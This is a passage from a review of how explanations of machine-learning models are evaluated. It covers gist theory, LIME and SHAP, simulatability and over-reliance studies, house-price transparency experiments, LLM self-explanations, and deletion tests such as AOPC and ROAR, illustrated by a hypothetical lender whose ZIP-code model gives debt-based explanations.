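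Broniatowski concluded that no single measure of interpretability or explainability applies to all people, but he thought it might be possible to define a measure relative to the skills and traits expected of each intended audience. For instance, a bank could test its refusal letters on people whose numeracy matches that of its applicants, and its technical reports on engineers. This is a sensible way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful, though not whether it is accurate.

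Building such a profile is difficult. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) measured these traits in 205 people from Amazon's crowdwork platform. Scores for numeracy and cognitive reflection had a correlation of 0.72, and a statistical analysis grouped all the questions into one factor, so the two tests may largely measure the same thing. Participants who claimed more experience in data science tended to score lower on the numeracy test (a correlation of −0.56). An organization that relied on readers to rate their own expertise could therefore give the most technical explanations to the people least able to use them.

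Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own reasoning, while laypeople are more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. But physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, so expertise does not fully determine how a reader responds.

### LIME, SHAP and the case for simple models

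Broniatowski thought that LIME and SHAP, which score each feature's contribution to an output, offered neither a real explanation nor an interpretation. LIME describes a simplified model whose results merely correlate with those of the original near one case. In one example, a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and LIME showed that it had relied on the snow in the background. A developer can use this to repair the classifier, but LIME does not show how well the classifier does on photographs without snow. SHAP likewise does not show where its scores stop applying. Broniatowski compared the danger to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Before the accident, NASA engineers had applied a model outside its proper range and concluded that a foam strike on the wing posed no threat.

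Broniatowski also wrote that these methods provide correlation without causation. This is too strong for LIME, which runs a kind of experiment on the model by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. LIME then summarizes the results with a simpler model, which can mislead people who apply it too widely. Broniatowski's claim is better supported for causes in the outside world. For example, a high SHAP score for debt does not show that debt makes borrowers default.

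Rudin proposed avoiding these problems by using a simple model in the first place. Broniatowski agreed that data scientists could then understand the model's workings, but he denied that simplicity alone makes a model interpretable to anyone else. He cited a list of rules for predicting which customers will leave a telecommunications company. Under one rule, certain customers who joined less than a year ago and have fiber-optic internet have a 70% chance of leaving. A manager could apply this rule without training, but she would not learn from it why these customers leave or whether a discount would keep them.

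His other example is a model of the risks of pneumonia, with a separate curve for most features so that doctors could examine each one. The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The model attributed the benefit of this treatment to asthma.

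Broniatowski and Rudin could both cite this case. Recognizing that the asthma curve was absurd took medical knowledge, and a patient would have learned little from it, so the model's simplicity did not make it meaningful to everyone. But the curve described exactly what the model did, which is why doctors could find the mistake. An opaque model with a plausible separate explanation might have hidden it. The two disagree partly because they define interpretability differently. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know of the subject, while Broniatowski thinks interpretability depends on what a particular reader takes from the output. Rudin has the better argument on accuracy.

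### Measuring understanding with questionnaires

Broniatowski and colleagues set out to measure interpretability and explainability separately. Their simplest tool was a pair of self-report scales, on which people rate statements about how well they understand a system. The two scales had Cronbach's alphas of 0.90 and 0.94. Cronbach's alpha is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that shows how consistently people answer the items on a scale. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, the standardized version is:

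*alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Six items with an average correlation of 0.6 have an alpha of 3.6 / 4, or 0.90. Researchers usually accept an alpha above about 0.7, so both scales scored well. But alpha measures only whether the answers agree with each other. An applicant who believed a false story about her debts could agree strongly with every statement on a scale, and her consistent answers would raise its alpha. Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports "cannot indicate whether a misinterpretation or incorrect explanation has occurred".

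It is also unclear whether the scales measure two different things. In the published study by Gleaves and Broniatowski, the interpretability scale included "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying", and the explainability scale included "I can explain how the system generated its output". Their alphas were 0.91 and 0.89. Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.74, or about 0.82 after a standard correction for measurement error. Either the two ideas are closer to most people than the theory suggests, or participants were mainly reporting whether they liked the system. The interpretability scale also included the item "I can explain what the system's results mean", which probably blurred the distinction. There was some sign of a distinction, since numeracy and mathematical confidence predicted ratings of interpretability but did not significantly predict ratings of explainability.

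Gleaves and Broniatowski also tested whether gist improves decisions. Participants used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how links spread on social media, to judge whether a link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. All of them read a tutorial on how the tool calculates its statistics. Some also read "The Bottom Line", which gave the gist of what the statistics mean. For example, it said that a high "breakout score", which counts the platforms on which a link attracted attention, might indicate a coordinated campaign. On a seven-point scale, participants who read only the tutorial rated the clearly coordinated link about 1 point higher than the uncoordinated one, compared with about 2 points for those who also read "The Bottom Line". The overall effect on discernment was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly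 for any single link.

The result supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. The basic tutorial gave no guidance on how to judge a link, so the people with the gist text had more information as well as a simpler presentation. Gleaves and Broniatowski also took the correct answers from the tool's own statistics, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the tool was wrong. It shows that people learned to read the tool as its designers intended, which is an important part of understanding. Ratings of interpretability rose by only 0.37 points with the gist text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). People got better at the task without clearly feeling that they understood the system better, so a questionnaire alone might have missed the improvement.

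Broniatowski and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, gist endorsement. Researchers write down the possible bottom-line meanings of a model's inputs, workings and output, and ask people how far they agree with each. They then test for mediation, that is, whether the output affects decisions through these meanings. If a doctor follows a model because she concludes that antibiotics would be pointless, her agreement with that statement should account for much of the model's influence on her. In *Evaluating Physician Decision Making in Inpatient Antibiotic Prescription*, Arar, Reyna and colleagues (2021) used a similar format without a model. They sent 76 hospital doctors the case of an inpatient with a possible urinary tract infection and asked them to rate statements about prescribing from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

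Broniatowski and colleagues plan to combine these measures in an experiment. Medical students, residents and senior doctors would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to hypothetical emergency patients, such as a 39-year-old woman who has had a cough, sore throat and fever for nine days. One group would work without a model. Six others would receive advice from either a logistic regression or a decision tree, along with a verbatim description of the model, its gist in computer science terms, or its gist in clinical terms. Each participant would see eight cases, one for each combination of whether the medical guideline, an expert's gist and the model favor withholding antibiotics.

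The team predicts that experienced doctors will rely on gist and be less influenced by the model, and that people with a poorer grasp of the gist will defer to the model even when it is wrong. The slides list finishing the survey and running a pilot as next steps, and Broniatowski and colleagues do not appear to have published any results since. Because the cases include conflicts between the model and the guideline, the experiment could distinguish understanding from obedience. It does not include a false explanation, but both models are simple enough for the researchers to know exactly how they work, so they could easily give some doctors an incorrect account and see who notices.

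### Predicting what people will believe

A rival theory suggests that few would notice. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people initially expect an AI to decide as they would, and then judge its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given themselves. They expressed this in a formula for saliency maps, the images that highlight which pixels mattered to a classification:

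*belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief before × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]*

Similarity measures how closely the map matches the regions that people would mark to justify the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. λ sets how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI labeled a photograph "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". She then sees a map whose similarity to people's markings is 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill". If λ is 4, her belief in "quill" rises to about 83%.

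Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had labeled wrongly. Some participants outlined the parts they considered important for a label. Others guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen, with or without a saliency map. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average answers for each image and became worse when the researchers replaced the psychological measure of similarity with a cruder one. This result is much more precise than any fuzzy-trace theory has produced for AI, though it covers only one kind of explanation and a choice between two labels.

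The formula has no term for whether the map is accurate. If Yang and colleagues are right, a false map that resembles what people would have drawn will persuade them as much as an accurate one, and an accurate map of reasoning they find strange may persuade them less. Clinicians seem to judge explanations similarly. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth". Agreement with a doctor's own judgment is a reasonable test of whether the system's reasoning is medically sound, but a poor test of whether the system actually reasoned that way.

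### People as a baseline for machines

People are also unreliable at explaining their own reasoning. The most striking evidence in the review by Phillips and colleagues comes from experiments on choice blindness. Usually, a participant chooses between two items, and the researcher secretly switches them and asks her to explain why she preferred the one she rejected. Many participants don't notice the switch and give reasons anyway. Researchers have found this with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and answers to a survey of moral opinions.

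These experiments are persuasive because the researcher knows that the participant never made the choice being explained, so no real reason for it can exist. They show that someone can produce a fluent, sincere explanation without access to any cause, though they do not prove that people's explanations of genuine choices are always false. Phillips and colleagues add evidence that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and that brain activity related to a decision can begin up to ten seconds before the person is aware of deciding. The brain recordings are weaker evidence against people's explanations, because a reason can be correct even if the person became aware of it late.

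Having to explain can also make decisions worse. Expert skills become automatic with practice and hard to put into words, and Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which describing a decision aloud interfered with making it. People detect lies more accurately through indirect judgments than when they have to say outright whether someone is lying. They also have some sense of when they are likely to be right, even if they can't say why, so asking an expert how confident she is may be more useful than asking for her reasons.

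The research on introspection that Broniatowski and his co-authors reviewed in the *Four Principles* report suggests that an expert's rationale may not be the cause of her decision, even if it is a good justification for it. This is a problem for his proposal that designers model interpretable AI on human experts, who can usually tell others how a decision serves their goals without describing every step that led to it. He called this a "grey box", between a fully transparent model and one that users have to trust blindly. A machine built to give such rationales could decide a loan application by ZIP code and then explain the decision by the applicant's debts, in terms that she understands and that suit the bank's goals.

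Phillips and colleagues note that some people want to hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, while others think it is enough for machines to be as good. The human record offers some support for the second view. One physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* said that many things doctors believe they do correctly "are perhaps flawed", and was open to help from AI. Interviewees in the same study still preferred to understand the AI's reasoning when it disagreed with them, and a false explanation could do the most damage in those cases.

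There is a strong case for holding machines to the higher standard on explanation accuracy. A loan officer who misreports her reasons affects her own customers, but a lender's model can repeat the same false reason to every applicant. Having to explain a decision also doesn't impair a machine's judgment, as it might a person's, at least when a separate program writes the explanation afterward. Most importantly, machines are easier to test than people. An engineer can submit an application to the model, change only the ZIP code, and submit it again, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application.

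## Experiments on whether people understand an explanation

NIST's Meaningful principle concerns the reader, so the natural way to test an explanation is to give it to people and see what they can do with it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real work. For example, a bank's loan officers might review applications with and without explanations while a researcher counts the bad decisions they catch. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, for example by asking laypeople to predict what a model will decide about invented applicants. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property,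 such as the number of branches in a decision tree, as a substitute for understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluation without people mainly when experiments with people have already validated that type of model. They consider success with real users on a real task strong evidence because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but specialists' time is expensive. Laypeople are easier to recruit, and the most informative experiments so far have given them simplified tasks.

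### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, she sees an input, such as a loan application, and predicts the decision. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an application, the model's decision on it and an altered version of the application, and predicts the decision on the altered version. (Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version was harder: participants had to say what change would produce a desired output.) *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the counterfactual test as two predictions by the same predictor, P:

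*prediction without explanation = P(x, y, x′)*

*prediction with explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)*

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer, x′ is the altered input and e is the explanation. The benefit of the explanation is the accuracy of the second prediction minus the accuracy of the first.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both kinds of simulation to compare five explanation methods. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions in 39 test sessions. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods were LIME; Anchor, which finds a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output; a prototype model,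 which compares each input with a similar known case; a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that flips the output; and a composite of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new ones, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and made the predictions again. Some earlier experiments had asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations described, which is trivial with a method like LIME because it displays the model's estimated probability.

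The table gives the students' accuracy without explanations and the change in percentage points with each method. The two left columns and the two right columns divide the same predictions in different ways. An asterisk marks a result with p < 0.05.

| | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
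| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance even if no method worked. The estimates are also imprecise: the true benefit of LIME on income records could be between about 2 and 20 points. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that other methods may help by amounts their experiment was too small to detect. But the results give little support to the common assumption that an explanation from a well-known method will help people understand a model.

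In one case, Anchor's explanation failed because it described what was sufficient for the original output but not what was necessary. The network rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that single word as the condition for the rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and students couldn't use it to predict the new rating, which was negative.

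Combining explanation methods did not clearly help, although Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment on game-playing agents in which people did best with two kinds of explanation together. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a program would answer questions about it.

### How a higher average can hide worse predictions

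Hase and Bansal chose their cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. Suppose instead that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people correctly predict its output in 64 of the 80 cases where it is right and 6 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations, they correctly predict 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but at the same rates, it would be 55% both with and without explanations if the model were wrong in half the cases.

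| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases | If half the cases were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 70% | 55% |
| With explanations | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76% | 55% |

Reporting only the overall result would show a six-point improvement and hide the fact that people became worse at predicting the model's errors. A loan officer whose job is to stop bad decisions most needs to predict those errors. The explanations probably just made people more likely to expect a correct answer. Someone who knew every correct answer and always assumed the model would give it would score 80%, better than either group, without predicting a single error.

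The last column applies the same success rates to a test in which half the cases are errors, as in Hase and Bansal's design, and the apparent benefit disappears. However, a balanced test shows participants a far less reliable model than the one in use, so it may be better to keep a realistic mix and report the two success rates separately. In that case the researcher needs many more than 20 errors, because a fall from 6 correct predictions to 4 could easily be due to chance.

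### Transparent models and house prices

Even a perfectly accurate explanation can make people worse at noticing errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, demonstrated this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon's crowdwork platform. They published their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, a weighted sum of the apartment's features. (Phillips and colleagues mistakenly describe the models as logistic regressions.)

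The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and others used one with eight. Some users of each model could see its weights and others could not, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models made the same prediction for each apartment in the main comparison, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

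People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), and people who could see all eight weights were the worst. But being better at guessing the predictions did not lead people to use the model better. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

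The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though seeing the weights should have made the mistake easier to spot. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

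In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved toward the model's prediction:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|*

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people gave the simple visible model no more weight than the complex hidden one. But this time, people who could see the model's weights were not significantly worse at correcting the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference was no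 longer significant when there was one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits this account well. The researchers had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so someone looking for a flaw in a transparent model can find it. But most participants were only trying to estimate a price.

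### Explanations and joint accuracy

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether people who receive it make better decisions. Many studies have found that they do. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone was usually more accurate than people who had its help. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with AI help and 87.0% for the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

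Bansal and colleagues chose cases in which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. On the reviews, the largest bonuses went to participants who got more than 90% right, so nobody could earn them by copying the AI.

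On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, which was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation, they reached 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). In the other two tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence.

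This lack of overall change hid two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people became more likely to accept its answer either way. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Book reviews were an exception. People who saw explanations of the AI's chosen answer were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to trust the AI less.

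The team also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made participants less inclined to agree with doubtful recommendations but did not significantly improve their final decisions, possibly because people who suspect an answer is wrong still have to find the right one.

No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, using a test-preparation book for the correct answers and inventing a supporting argument for each wrong one. Participants saw these as the AI's explanations, but they described nothing that had happened inside the model. For the reviews, a researcher picked out persuasive phrases, which some participants saw instead of LIME's highlights. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the researcher's version useful, against 38% for the comparable LIME version,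 though their decisions were no better. Bansal and colleagues did not test the difference in perceived usefulness for significance, but it suggests that people may prefer an explanation with no connection to the model over one meant to describe it.

### Satisfaction, trust and understanding

The easiest way to measure meaningfulness is to ask people what they think of an explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) provides an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which users rate seven statements from 1 to 5. One statement is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail", and others cover whether the explanation seems complete, is useful to the person's goals, and shows how accurate the system is. Independent researchers use a similar checklist to judge the explanation itself before users see it. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction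 as the degree to which people *feel* they sufficiently understand a system, and they warn that a satisfied person's understanding may be "piecemeal or flawed".

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, completeness, consistency, trust and other qualities. Explanations that scored well on one quality often scored well on the others. Good explanations may really have all these qualities, or people may form one general impression and repeat it on every question.

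To compare ratings with actual understanding, Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then checked whether high ratings went with correct predictions. For movie reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This does not rule out a small relationship, but ratings give little basis for choosing between methods. The composite method received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

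Trust is a separate matter. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood visual displays of an AI's decision-making better, and trusted the AI more, when given explanations written by a language model. A one-point increase in perceived understanding went with an increase of about 0.68 points in perceived trust. But explanations do not always increase trust. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites an experiment in which saliency maps for a model that guesses people's ages had no effect on it.

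Whether more trust is a good result depends on the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified. If a lender tells a woman it refused her a loan because of her ZIP code, she understands the decision but will probably be dissatisfied and trust the lender less. A vague remark about her "overall credit profile" might leave her more satisfied and more trusting but unable to predict the lender's decisions. Satisfaction depends largely on whether an explanation is clear and agreeable, and trust on whether the system seems competent, so a person can have both without knowing what the model will do next.

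### User studies of language models

Language models can write their own explanations, which are usually fluent and easy to read. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations improve people's predictions of a model's answers. The study used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, a "robot's" answer and a variation on the question. They were asked to predict the robot's answer to the variation, not the correct answer, and then saw the robot's explanation as well. There were 50 original questions, each with seven variations, and the robot was GPT-4, by then an old model.

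The explanations improved people's predictions. They also helped language models acting as judges on the same test, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The size of the benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had varied the question. Reasoning the model wrote before its answer helped about as much as a justification it wrote afterward.

This is more encouraging than Hase and Bansal's results, but the explanations may have helped by teaching people facts about the topic. An explanation that mentions when laptops first appeared, for example, helps people answer many follow-up questions about laptops, whatever model they are trying to predict. The stronger judge, which presumably knew more of the facts already, gained only half as much. Separate results for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would be the best evidence that people had learned about GPT-4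 in particular.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found much less benefit when models explained mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. Its predictors were five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show how many people would be misled, but anyone who relied on those claims would have made the same errors.

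Longer answers are harder to test because a person can predict "yes" or "no" but cannot list every essay a model might write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) proposes breaking the text into single pieces of information and checking whether the pieces a reader would expect from the explanation appear in the model's next answer.

### How a false explanation can pass

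The lender discussed earlier has a model that decides by ZIP code, while its explanations cite debt. Applicants find the explanations clear and complete, so satisfaction is high. People trust the system because debt is a respectable reason for a bank to consider. If most of the model's decisions are sound, loan officers who find the explanations convincing will follow it more often and make better decisions. The explanation even passes a forward simulation test. Debt and ZIP code usually point to the same decision, so a person who predicts the model's decisions from debt will be right 95% of the time, like the surrogate that considered only debt.

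Counterfactual simulation can expose an explanation that cites debt when the model relies on ZIP code, but only if the test changes the two separately. Suppose a researcher takes 100 approved applicants with low debts and favored ZIP codes. She gives 50 of them high debts and moves the other 50 to unfavored ZIP codes, changing nothing else. The model still approves the first 50 but refuses the second 50. Someone who believes the explanation expects the reverse and is wrong in all 100 cases, while someone with no explanation could get about 50 right by guessing.

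The researcher has to think of varying the ZIP code. If she changes only income and debt, she will see participants predict some decisions badly but may conclude that they misread the explanation. An accurate explanation full of jargon could produce equally poor predictions. Because simulation tests accuracy and clarity together, a low score does not show which one is lacking. A high score is evidence of accuracy only for the kinds of change the researcher tried.

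### Better tasks and more realistic users

Supporters of user studies can attribute many of these problems to poorly designed tasks and unrepresentative participants. The house-price experiments are good evidence for the first point, since visible weights did no detectable harm when people made their own estimates beforehand or received a warning. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's recommendation only after a person has given an initial answer, though this would take longer. Other researchers are changing the explanations themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes conflicting findings in research on explanations and reliance, and compares explanations of a model's fact-checking verdict with explanations of why the model is uncertain about it.

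Results might also differ with realistic users. Bansal and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to experts in fields such as medicine, and doctors did spot the absurd asthma curve in the pneumonia model. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the crowd workers' results, because they earned a bonus for every correct answer and had to pass a screening test, which only 35% of the LSAT recruits did. Expertise also mainly helps people spot bad reasoning. A loan officer knows that debt is a sensible reason to refuse someone, so she may be especially ready to believe a false explanation that cites it.

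Realism can make a false explanation harder to detect. In a bank's actual applications, debt and ZIP code usually go together, so a study that used only those applications would have few cases that separate the two. Hase and Bansal's altered movie reviews contained phrases that no critic would write, but such artificial cases often reveal what a model depends on. The best compromise is probably to test realistic users on some unrealistic cases. A bank could ask its own loan officers to predict the model's decisions on applications in which debt and ZIP code vary independently, and report separately how well they predict its mistakes.

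Hoffman and colleagues also describe a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors that the researcher has planted in an explanation. A bank could use it to learn how often its staff notice a false reason. However, the researcher must already know the true reason to plant a false one.

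## Accuracy tests that change the model's input

An engineer who cannot see a model's reasons can still test an explanation by changing the model's input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. This test involves no readers, so it avoids a problem with simulation experiments, where an unclear explanation can be mistaken for a false one.

Fidelity, the usual measure for surrogate models, skips the alteration and only compares outputs on existing cases. This is how a surrogate that considers only debt could score 95% on the lender's ZIP code model. The 1,000 applicants might divide like this:

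| | Low debt (surrogate approves) | High debt (surrogate refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| Favored ZIP code (model approves) | 575 | 25 |
| Unfavored ZIP code (model refuses) | 25 | 375 |

The only evidence that the surrogate's reason is false comes from the 50 applicants in the two cells where it disagrees with the model, and the lender might dismiss them as noise. If an engineer instead wrote 1,000 artificial applications, with 250 in each cell, the surrogate would match the model on 500 of them, no better than chance. Its fidelity would fall only because the applicants were different. High fidelity helps predict decisions about similar applicants, but it doesn't show why the model made those decisions.

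### Deleting features in order of importance

A more direct test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a version for heatmaps, another name for saliency maps. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap scores. They then replaced the top square with random colors, recorded the classifier's score for its original answer, replaced the second square as well, and so on. The score should fall quickly if the heatmap is accurate. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all images:

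*AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum from k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(x with the top k squares replaced)]*

For example, if the classifier's score goes from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.3 as the top two squares disappear, the AOPC is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.33. A heatmap that ranked the same two squares in the opposite order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for an AOPC of 0.23.

Samek and colleagues replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, about 16% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's score backward through the network, did better than the two other methods. The researchers helped invent LRP but argue that the test does not favor it. Heatmaps based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did worse than a random ranking on one collection. The classifier had learned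 from a different collection, and the researchers suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

This test would show that the lender's explanation is false, because replacing an applicant's debt with a typical figure would never change the decision, while replacing her ZIP code could. The results are harder to interpret when several features carry the same information, or when the input is a photograph, since parts of an image are hard to remove cleanly.

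### Retraining after deletion

When deleting pixels lowers a classifier's score, the pixels may have been important, or the classifier may never have seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

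Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining. Researchers make a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets and replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmap method has identified informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and percentage.

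They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A ranking that put the uninformative features first should do badly. Without retraining, it seemed to do well because accuracy fell quickly anyway. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

They then tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on two of the collections with 90% of pixels removed. A lower figure means a better heatmap.

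| How the researchers chose the pixels to remove | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 9.2% | 15.7% |

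Three popular methods, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than a random ranking, except that Guided Backprop did slightly better at the 10% level. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both make 15 heatmaps from slightly noisy copies of the same image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the heatmaps, while VarGrad calculates their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helped so much.

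ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by testing a different model from the one that needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that its results reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. In the lender's case, if an engineer deletes the ZIP codes and trains a new model to reproduce the old decisions, it will learn to use debt and get 95% of them right. ROAR would then rate ZIP code as nearly irrelevant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they test several levels of deletion.

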